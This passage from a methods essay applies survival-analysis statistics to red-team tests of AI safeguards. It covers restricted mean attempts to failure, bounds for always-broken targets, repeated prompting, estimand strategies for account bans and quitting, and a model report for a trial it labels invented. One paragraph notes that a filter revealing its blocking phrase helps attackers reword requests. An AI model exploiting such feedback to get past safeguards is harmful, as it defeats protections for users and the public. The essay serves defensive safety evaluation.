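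A developer can read it as the average number of attempts that the safeguard adds per target, if the attacker stops at the first success or after K attempts. In the example it is 1.74 attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.41 to 2.08.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interpret the same number another way in *Doubly Robust Estimators of the Restricted Mean Time in Favor Estimands*. Suppose we draw one target at random from each arm and follow both up to attempt K. The number is the average count of attempts that begin with only the safeguarded target unbroken, minus the average count that begin with only the other target unbroken. In the example, these averages are 3.08 and 1.34, which again gives a difference of 1.74. They also point out that survival probabilities and restricted means have a clear causal interpretation in a randomised trial, whereas the hazard ratio's interpretation depends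 on proportional hazards.

The restricted mean depends on the attempt budget K even more than the unbroken share does. The safeguard in the example adds 0.45 attempts with a budget of five, 1.74 with ten and 20 with fifty. Each figure is correct for its own budget, so "the safeguard adds 1.74 attempts" means little unless the budget is stated. With a budget of ten, the restricted mean also gives a break at attempt nine almost the same value as no break at all, which a developer worried about any leak may not want.

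### Ranking the targets

A rank comparison measures how often a random target with the safeguard outlasts a random target without it. Targets that survive to K tie for longest survival, whichever arm they are in, and a tie counts as half a win. If the safeguard has no effect, the result is 50%. In the example, the safeguarded target lasts longer in 52% of pairs, breaks sooner in 29% and ties in 19%, so the result is 62%.

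Ranks are useful when the units of time are hard to interpret. Going from one attempt to two may matter more than going from 41 to 42, and a rank comparison doesn't require anyone to decide how much more. But the comparison discards the size of the delay. If every target breaks at attempt 2 without a safeguard, a safeguard that holds until attempt 3 and one that holds until attempt 90 both score 100%.

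Ties are a problem when most targets survive. If 95% of targets survive without the safeguard and 99% survive with it, at least 94% of pairs are ties, and the score will be close to 50% even though the safeguard prevented four fifths of the breaks.

A rank comparison can also make a safeguard look harmful when it helps most targets. Suppose a safeguard changes the times of three targets from 2, 4 and 6 attempts to 3, 5 and 1. Two of the three last longer, but if each time with the safeguard is compared with each time without it, the safeguarded time is longer in only three of the nine pairs. If the same prompts go to both versions, the researcher can avoid this by comparing each prompt's results across the two versions.

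For most safeguard tests, the difference in M(K) is probably the best main result, reported with S(K) and the full curves. Ranks work better as a check that the conclusion doesn't depend on a few very long or very short times.

### Which average, and how to sharpen it

When human testers attack several targets each, "the average effect" can mean the average over targets or the average over testers. Suppose one tester attacks 90 targets, on which a filter adds one attempt each, and another attacks 10 targets, on which it adds five. The average over targets is 1.4 attempts and the average over testers is 3. Fang and colleagues discuss this for trials that randomise whole hospitals or villages, where the two averages differ if the effect varies with group size. A red-teamer therefore has to state which average the test is meant to estimate. To calculate a confidence interval, Fang and colleagues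 recompute the result leaving out one group at a time, and a red-teamer can do the same with testers.

They also show how to use traits recorded before assignment, such as a prompt's topic. Their estimator combines a model that predicts the time to failure with one that predicts who leaves the study early. It is doubly robust, meaning that in large samples it gives the right answer if either model is right. Even when nobody leaves early, adjusting for these traits can make the estimate more precise. Adjusting for anything recorded after assignment, such as the number of refusals, brings back the bias from conditioning on what happens after treatment.

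### Accelerated failure time models

A developer may want to say that a safeguard makes a model last three times as long, whatever the budget. An accelerated failure time model provides such a number by assuming that the safeguard multiplies times by a constant factor:

log T = μ + βx + ε,

where x is 1 with the safeguard and 0 without it, μ is the average of log T without the safeguard, and ε is the variation between targets. The factor is exp(β), and the survival curves are related by S₁(k) = S₀(k/exp(β)). If the factor is 3, the share unbroken after 30 attempts with the safeguard equals the share unbroken after 10 without it.

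The factor describes all the assigned targets, whereas a hazard ratio compares only those that have survived so far. It can also recover the part of an effect that would appear only after a short budget runs out. If every target has a 10% chance of breaking at each attempt and the safeguard halves that chance, M(10) rises only from 6.5 to 8.0 attempts, but a model that assumes constant risk would correctly estimate that times roughly double.

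With the safeguard, 60% of those targets are unbroken when testing stops, so the model extrapolates their failure times from the assumed shape of the distribution. If half of them could never break, the data up to attempt ten might look much the same, but the true average failure time would be infinite.

The assumption of a single factor can also be wrong. In the soft-and-hard example, at least a quarter of the targets break at the first attempt in both arms, so the factor at the 25th percentile is 1. The median moves from attempt three without the safeguard to beyond the budget with it, so the factor at the median is more than 3. Analysts can easily check the assumption by comparing several percentiles of the two curves. If the factors differ greatly, they should report the curves instead of a single factor.

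### Bounds for targets that break either way

Some readers will still want to know whether the safeguard slows the attacks it fails to stop. This is an effect on the always-broken group, the targets that would break within the budget in both arms. Nobody can identify these targets from a single run of each, but the data limit how large the effect can be.

Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, developed such bounds for outcomes that exist for only some participants. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009), David Lee derived simpler bounds by adding an assumption called monotonicity. For a safeguard, monotonicity means that every target that breaks with the safeguard would also break without it. The targets that break with the safeguard are therefore the always-broken group. The targets that break without it include both that group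 and the targets that the safeguard would have protected.

In the example, 82.5% of targets break without the safeguard and 50.0% with it. The protected targets therefore make up (82.5 − 50.0)/82.5, or 39%, of the broken targets in the control arm. The researcher doesn't know which 39%, so the method is applied twice, assuming first that they were the earliest to break and then that they were the latest. Of the roughly 825 broken control targets, 300 broke at attempt one, 170 at attempt two, 103 at attempt three and the rest later.

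1. Suppose the protected targets were the slowest to break. Removing the slowest 325 leaves 300 breaks at attempt one, 170 at attempt two and 30 at attempt three, with an average of 1.46 attempts.
2. Suppose they were the quickest to break. Removing the quickest 325 takes out all the breaks at attempt one and 25 at attempt two. The average of the others is 4.32 attempts.
3. The always-broken targets average 1.99 attempts with the safeguard, so its effect on them is between 1.99 − 4.32 = −2.33 and 1.99 − 1.46 = +0.53 attempts.

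The true effect in this example is zero. The direct comparison of broken targets gave −1.05, which looked like evidence that the safeguard speeds up attacks. The bounds correctly allow for an effect in either direction. Lee proves that the bounds are as narrow as the data and the assumption allow. A confidence interval would be somewhat wider because it also accounts for sampling error.

If the safeguard increases the share of broken targets, the analyst trims the safeguard arm instead. The same method works for the harmfulness of the first successful answer, which exists only for broken targets. The bounds are more useful for harmfulness than for times.

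#### How much the bounds can tell

The width of the bounds depends on how much the safeguard changes the share of broken targets. Lee studied the Job Corps, an American training programme that admitted young people by lottery, to find its effect on hourly wages. Wages exist only for people with jobs, and at week 90 they were missing for about 54% of participants. But nearly the same share had jobs in both arms, so the bounds on the effect ran only from 4.2% to 4.3%. For a later week, bounds that assumed nothing about who had jobs ran from about −75% to +80%.

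Trimming therefore works poorly when the safeguard works well. If the safeguard cuts the share of broken targets from 80% to 8%, the analyst has to remove nine tenths of the broken control targets, and will usually learn very little about delay from the result.

When the two shares are equal, there is nothing to trim, and the direct comparison is valid under monotonicity. Lee describes a partial check of monotonicity for that case, comparing traits recorded before assignment. If the broken prompts in one arm are mostly about fraud and those in the other are mostly about weapons, different targets broke and monotonicity is false, but similar traits don't prove that it holds.

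#### When a safeguard exposes targets

Monotonicity fails if a safeguard gives attackers information that helps them succeed. For example, a filter might identify the phrase that made it block a message. An attacker who would have received vague refusals from the unfiltered model could use that feedback to reword the request and succeed. Fine-tuning can also violate monotonicity if it makes a model safer on one topic but less safe on another.

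The assumption can also fail by chance, because language models answer partly at random. Suppose a safeguard lowers a target's chance of breaking from 10% to 9% at each attempt, and runs with and without it are independent. About 21% of such targets would survive ten attempts without the safeguard but break within ten with it. This hardly matters in the soft-and-hard example, since soft targets nearly always break and hard ones never break with the safeguard.

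Semenova (2020) found in *Better Lee Bounds* that monotonicity fails in Lee's own example, the Job Corps, and replaced it with a weaker version that lets the direction of the effect depend on recorded traits. A red-teamer could likewise trim the control arm for topics where the safeguard lowers the success rate and the safeguard arm for topics where it raises the rate. Trimming by topic doesn't help with luck, which affects success in both directions within a topic.

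An analyst can also drop the monotonicity assumption, as Zhang and Rubin's bounds do. The shares of targets broken in the two arms, 82.5% and 50.0%, add up to 132.5%, so at least 32.5% of targets must belong to the always-broken group. Trimming both arms to that share gives an effect between −4.24 and +1.45 attempts for this group. If the two shares add up to less than 100%, the group might be empty, and the data cannot bound the effect.

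An extra assumption narrows the bounds. *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"* (Imai, 2008) derives short formulas for when one group tends to have better outcomes than another. Here the analyst would assume that always-broken targets tend to break sooner than protected ones. Together with monotonicity, this puts the effect between −1.05 and +0.53, so the direct comparison is the most pessimistic result still possible. The assumption would be wrong for a filter that recognises well-known attacks, because such a filter stops the attacks that work at once and lets through the ones that take longer to develop.

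### Running the same prompt many times

Unlike a doctor, a red-teamer with an automated attack can return to the starting condition as often as necessary by sending the same prompt to either version of the model in a new conversation. The researcher can then estimate each prompt's chance of success in each arm. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated such chances in their experiment with 49 replies per prompt, but they did not compare safeguards.

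In the soft-and-hard example, suppose the researcher sends every prompt 100 times to each version. Soft prompts succeed about 50 times in each arm. Hard prompts succeed about 10 times without the safeguard and never with it. The researcher can then see that only the soft prompts succeed in both arms, taking about two attempts in each, so the effect on that group is close to zero. The bounds from single runs allowed any effect from −2.33 to +0.53.

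Zero successes in 100 runs doesn't prove that a prompt is safe, since its chance of success per run could still be as high as 3%. Selecting prompts by their results can also bias the estimates, because a prompt that succeeded once in 100 runs may have been lucky, and its estimated chance will then be too high. Using half the runs to sort the prompts and the other half to estimate the times avoids this bias.

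#### Continuing after the first success

Most automated tests stop at the first success. Those by Talokar and colleagues did, which saves money but leaves one recorded time per prompt, and that time is partly luck. If the tester instead makes G attempts on a prompt and H of them succeed, *Escaping Alignment* estimates the chance that the prompt survives any smaller budget of N attempts as

C(G − H, N) / C(G, N),

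where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible sets of N attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the chance of surviving ten attempts is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 81%. Averaging over prompts gives the survival curve for all of them.

The formula ignores the order of attempts, so it suits repeated prompts or independent rewordings. When an attacker revises each message based on the last reply, the attempts aren't interchangeable. The tester then has to repeat the whole attack from the start, and each complete attack gives one time to failure.

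In the soft-and-hard example, stopping at the first success takes about 10,300 attempts over both arms, while continuing to ten attempts every time takes 20,000. The extra attempts let the researcher see whether successes repeat and rescore every reply if the judge turns out to be unreliable.

#### What pairing adds to precision

Testing the same prompts in both arms removes differences in prompt difficulty between the arms. In the example, the 95% margin of error for the difference in M(10) is 0.33 attempts with 1,000 different prompts in each arm, but 0.20 with the same 1,000 prompts run once in each arm. Unpaired testing would need about 2.7 times as many runs to reach the smaller margin.

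Running the same prompts more times can reduce the margin to about 0.11 but no lower, because the safeguard helps some prompts more than others and the sample still contains only 1,000 prompts. A researcher who wants to generalise to other prompts eventually has to add prompts instead of runs.

Both the model and the attacker have to start each run afresh. An attacking program that stores successful wordings will carry them into the next run unless the researcher clears its memory. A commercial service may also change from one day to the next, so researchers should interleave runs of the two versions in random order. Nobody can reset a human tester's memory, so human tests still need separate testers for each version or a random order of versions.

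### Deciding in advance what a ban means

An analysis can keep every target and still give a confusing result if nobody has decided how to count a ban or an abandoned attack. Medical researchers have a standard procedure for this, set out in the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, known as E9(R1). The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, adopted the addendum in 2019.

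The addendum requires researchers to define the estimand before they choose a method of analysis. They must specify the treatments, the population, the variable measured on each participant, the summary that compares the groups, and how to handle intercurrent events. Intercurrent events are events after treatment begins that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists.

E9(R1) lists five strategies for such events, which *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* summarises by the values each one uses. For a red-team test with account bans, they become:

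| Strategy | Treatment of a banned attacker | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Keep counting if the attacker returns with a new account | How long does the target last in practice? |
| Composite | Count the target as unbroken for the full budget | How many targets break before a ban? |
| Hypothetical | Leave bans unenforced, or estimate what would have followed | How long would the target last if nobody were banned? |
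| While on treatment | Use only the attempts before the ban | How often do attempts succeed while the account is open? |
| Principal stratum | Study only attackers who would avoid a ban in both arms | How much does the safeguard slow those attackers? |

If bans are final and the developer wants to know how well the whole system works, the composite strategy is the natural choice. It gives the total effect, the same comparison as cumulative incidence. The treatment policy strategy can't be used when bans are final because, as ICH notes, nothing remains to measure after a terminal event. When attackers can return, the treatment policy strategy is the better choice, as long as the time they spend setting up new accounts counts towards the time to failure.

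The hypothetical strategy suits a developer who wants to test refusals separately from bans. ICH requires researchers to state exactly which scenario they mean. "If nobody were banned" could mean that the service has no bans, or that it has bans and attackers are careful enough to avoid them. Attackers would behave differently in these two scenarios.

The while-on-treatment strategy needs the most caution, because a safeguard that bans people sooner leaves fewer attempts to examine. ICH recommends reporting how long participants in each group lasted before the event. For the principal stratum strategy, it warns against substituting the people who actually had the event for the stratum, since they may be different kinds of people in each group. Comparing the targets that broke in one arm with those that broke in the other is the same mistake.

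#### Quitting and closed conversations

Whether a tester's departure is an intercurrent event depends on the reason for it. ICH distinguishes stopping a treatment, which also happens in ordinary medical practice, from leaving a study, which creates missing data. A tester who gives up after nine refusals is doing what some real attackers would do, so the researcher has to choose a strategy for handling it, whereas a tester who leaves because the session is over only creates missing data. The log should therefore give the reason, such as "gave up after repeated refusals" or "ran out of time", and not just "stopped".

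If a tester quits before breaking a target, a developer interested in casual misuse could count the target as unbroken. For determined attackers, it is better to estimate what would have happened if the tester had continued, which requires censoring weights or a second tester who takes over the target.

When a filter closes a conversation, the treatment policy strategy fits if the target is a prompt, and the composite strategy fits if the target is the conversation.

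A study can use different strategies for different events. *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), from the estimands working group EIWG, reports no consensus on whether to select the events that need a strategy by how often they are likely to occur or by how much they matter clinically. It also relays the view that the treatment policy strategy differs from the others because it covers events nobody thought to list. That is a good reason for red-teamers to make it the default for minor interruptions, such as a brief outage, and to save the other strategies for bans and quitting.

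### A model report

The following report is for an invented trial of an output filter, in which human testers attack the same model with or without it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average extra attempts to first failure that the filter causes, up to ten attempts, for these testers and prompts like these, with no account bans |
| Unit | One harmful prompt given to one tester |
| Clock | Messages sent, starting with the tester's first message on that prompt |
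| Event | First reply that meets the written harm criteria, according to a program and two people unaware of the arm |
| Budget K and stopping rule | Ten attempts; stop at the first confirmed success or at ten |
| Tester assignment | 60 testers, 30 randomly assigned to each arm; ten prompts each, dealt at random from 600; no contact between testers |
| Targets assigned | 300 without the filter, 300 with it |
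| Broken | 222 without, 130 with |
| Unbroken at ten attempts | 78 without, 160 with |
| Abandoned | 0 without; 10 with, all after attempt five, reason "gave up" |
| Closed conversations | Tester opens a new one and the count continues; 0 without, 410 with |
| Main analysis, fixed before the test | Difference in M(10) from Kaplan–Meier curves; interval from resampling whole testers |
| Main result | 7.48 − 5.20 = 2.28 more attempts (95% interval 1.5 to 3.0) |
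| Second result | 56% − 26% = 30 points more targets unbroken (20 to 40) |
| Sensitivity to quitting | 2.16 more attempts if all ten abandoned targets would have broken at attempt six, 2.29 if none would have broken |
| Missed successes | People reread 300 replies per arm that the program had passed as harmless, and found one harmful reply in each arm |

These are the full curves, as the percentage of targets unbroken after each attempt:

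| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 80 | 66 | 56 | 48 | 42 | 37 | 33 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| With the filter | 92 | 85 | 79 | 74 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 60 | 58 | 56 |

Readers can check the main result by adding up the values on each curve, from 100% before the first attempt through attempt nine. Those with a budget of five attempts can calculate M(5) from the same table, which gives a difference of 0.80 attempts (4.30 − 3.50).

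The intervals account for a correlation of 0.1 among each tester's ten results. Treating the 600 targets as independent would have given an interval of 1.7 to 2.8 for the main result, which is too narrow.

The report also shows that missed successes are a bigger weakness in the trial than quitting, which barely affects the result. One success was missed in 300 replies, but the true rate could be as high as 1.8%. The testers with the filter received about 2,070 replies that weren't counted as successes, so the program could have missed almost 40 harmful ones, compared with 130 recorded breaks. Rereading a few thousand replies would have been a better use of money than adding testers.

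#### Reporting hours

The invented trial counts messages because the log records them exactly, whereas hours of human work are harder to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic estimated them for its public red-teaming programme. The researchers divided time into equal intervals and counted a tester as active in every interval with at least one query. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours testers reported in a survey, and used resampling to express the uncertainty. They warn that the self-reported hours may be too high.

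This method is sensible for estimating a single total, but it could create a false difference between two arms. If the intervals last ten minutes, the method counts a full hour for a tester who sends a message every five minutes, but only twenty minutes for one who thinks for half an hour between messages. If a strong safeguard makes testers think longer, the method will undercount hours in that arm. Matching the log to the survey separately in each arm would reduce the error, and asking testers to start and stop a timer would be simpler.

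### What red-teaming guidance covers

For attack success rates, Chouldechova and colleagues set out in 2026 what a researcher has to define before comparing two figures. Their framework has three components:

- the criteria that make a response a success, as distinct from the judge that tries to apply them
- the distribution of harmful goals from which the test prompts come
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information

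The researcher also has to state how the attempts at each goal combine into one result, for instance whether one success in fifty tries counts as achieving the goal.

All of this also applies to times, and the model report covers each part. Its event and its missed successes correspond to the criteria and the judge, its prompts to the goals, and its clock and tester assignment to the conditions. The budget and stopping rule determine how attempts combine. A time to first failure needs more detail about what happened during testing, and the medical guidance helps with this. According to *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, trial reports should give the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each group, along with the main, sensitivity and supplementary results. A red-team report that did the same would list bans, closures and abandoned targets by arm and attempt number. Researchers who change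 the estimand during the trial have to amend the protocol, which makes it harder to choose a budget after seeing which one makes the safeguard look better.

Some red-teamers already report much of this. Talokar and colleagues state their budget and stopping rule, treat unbroken prompts as censored, and publish whole curves with intervals. They also had people check the judges' decisions on 570 samples for refusals and 260 for completed steps. Their study compares models and languages rather than randomised arms, so it didn't need to report tester assignment or quitting.

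The expert-hour figures from government testers and developers come with much less detail. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of 10 minutes with over 7 hours leaves out the number of testers and the exact threshold for success. Some of these omissions may be deliberate, since details of a working attack could help an attacker. But for every test, a developer could publish the number of testers, the budget, the number of failed attempts and the stopping rule without revealing anything about how an attack works.
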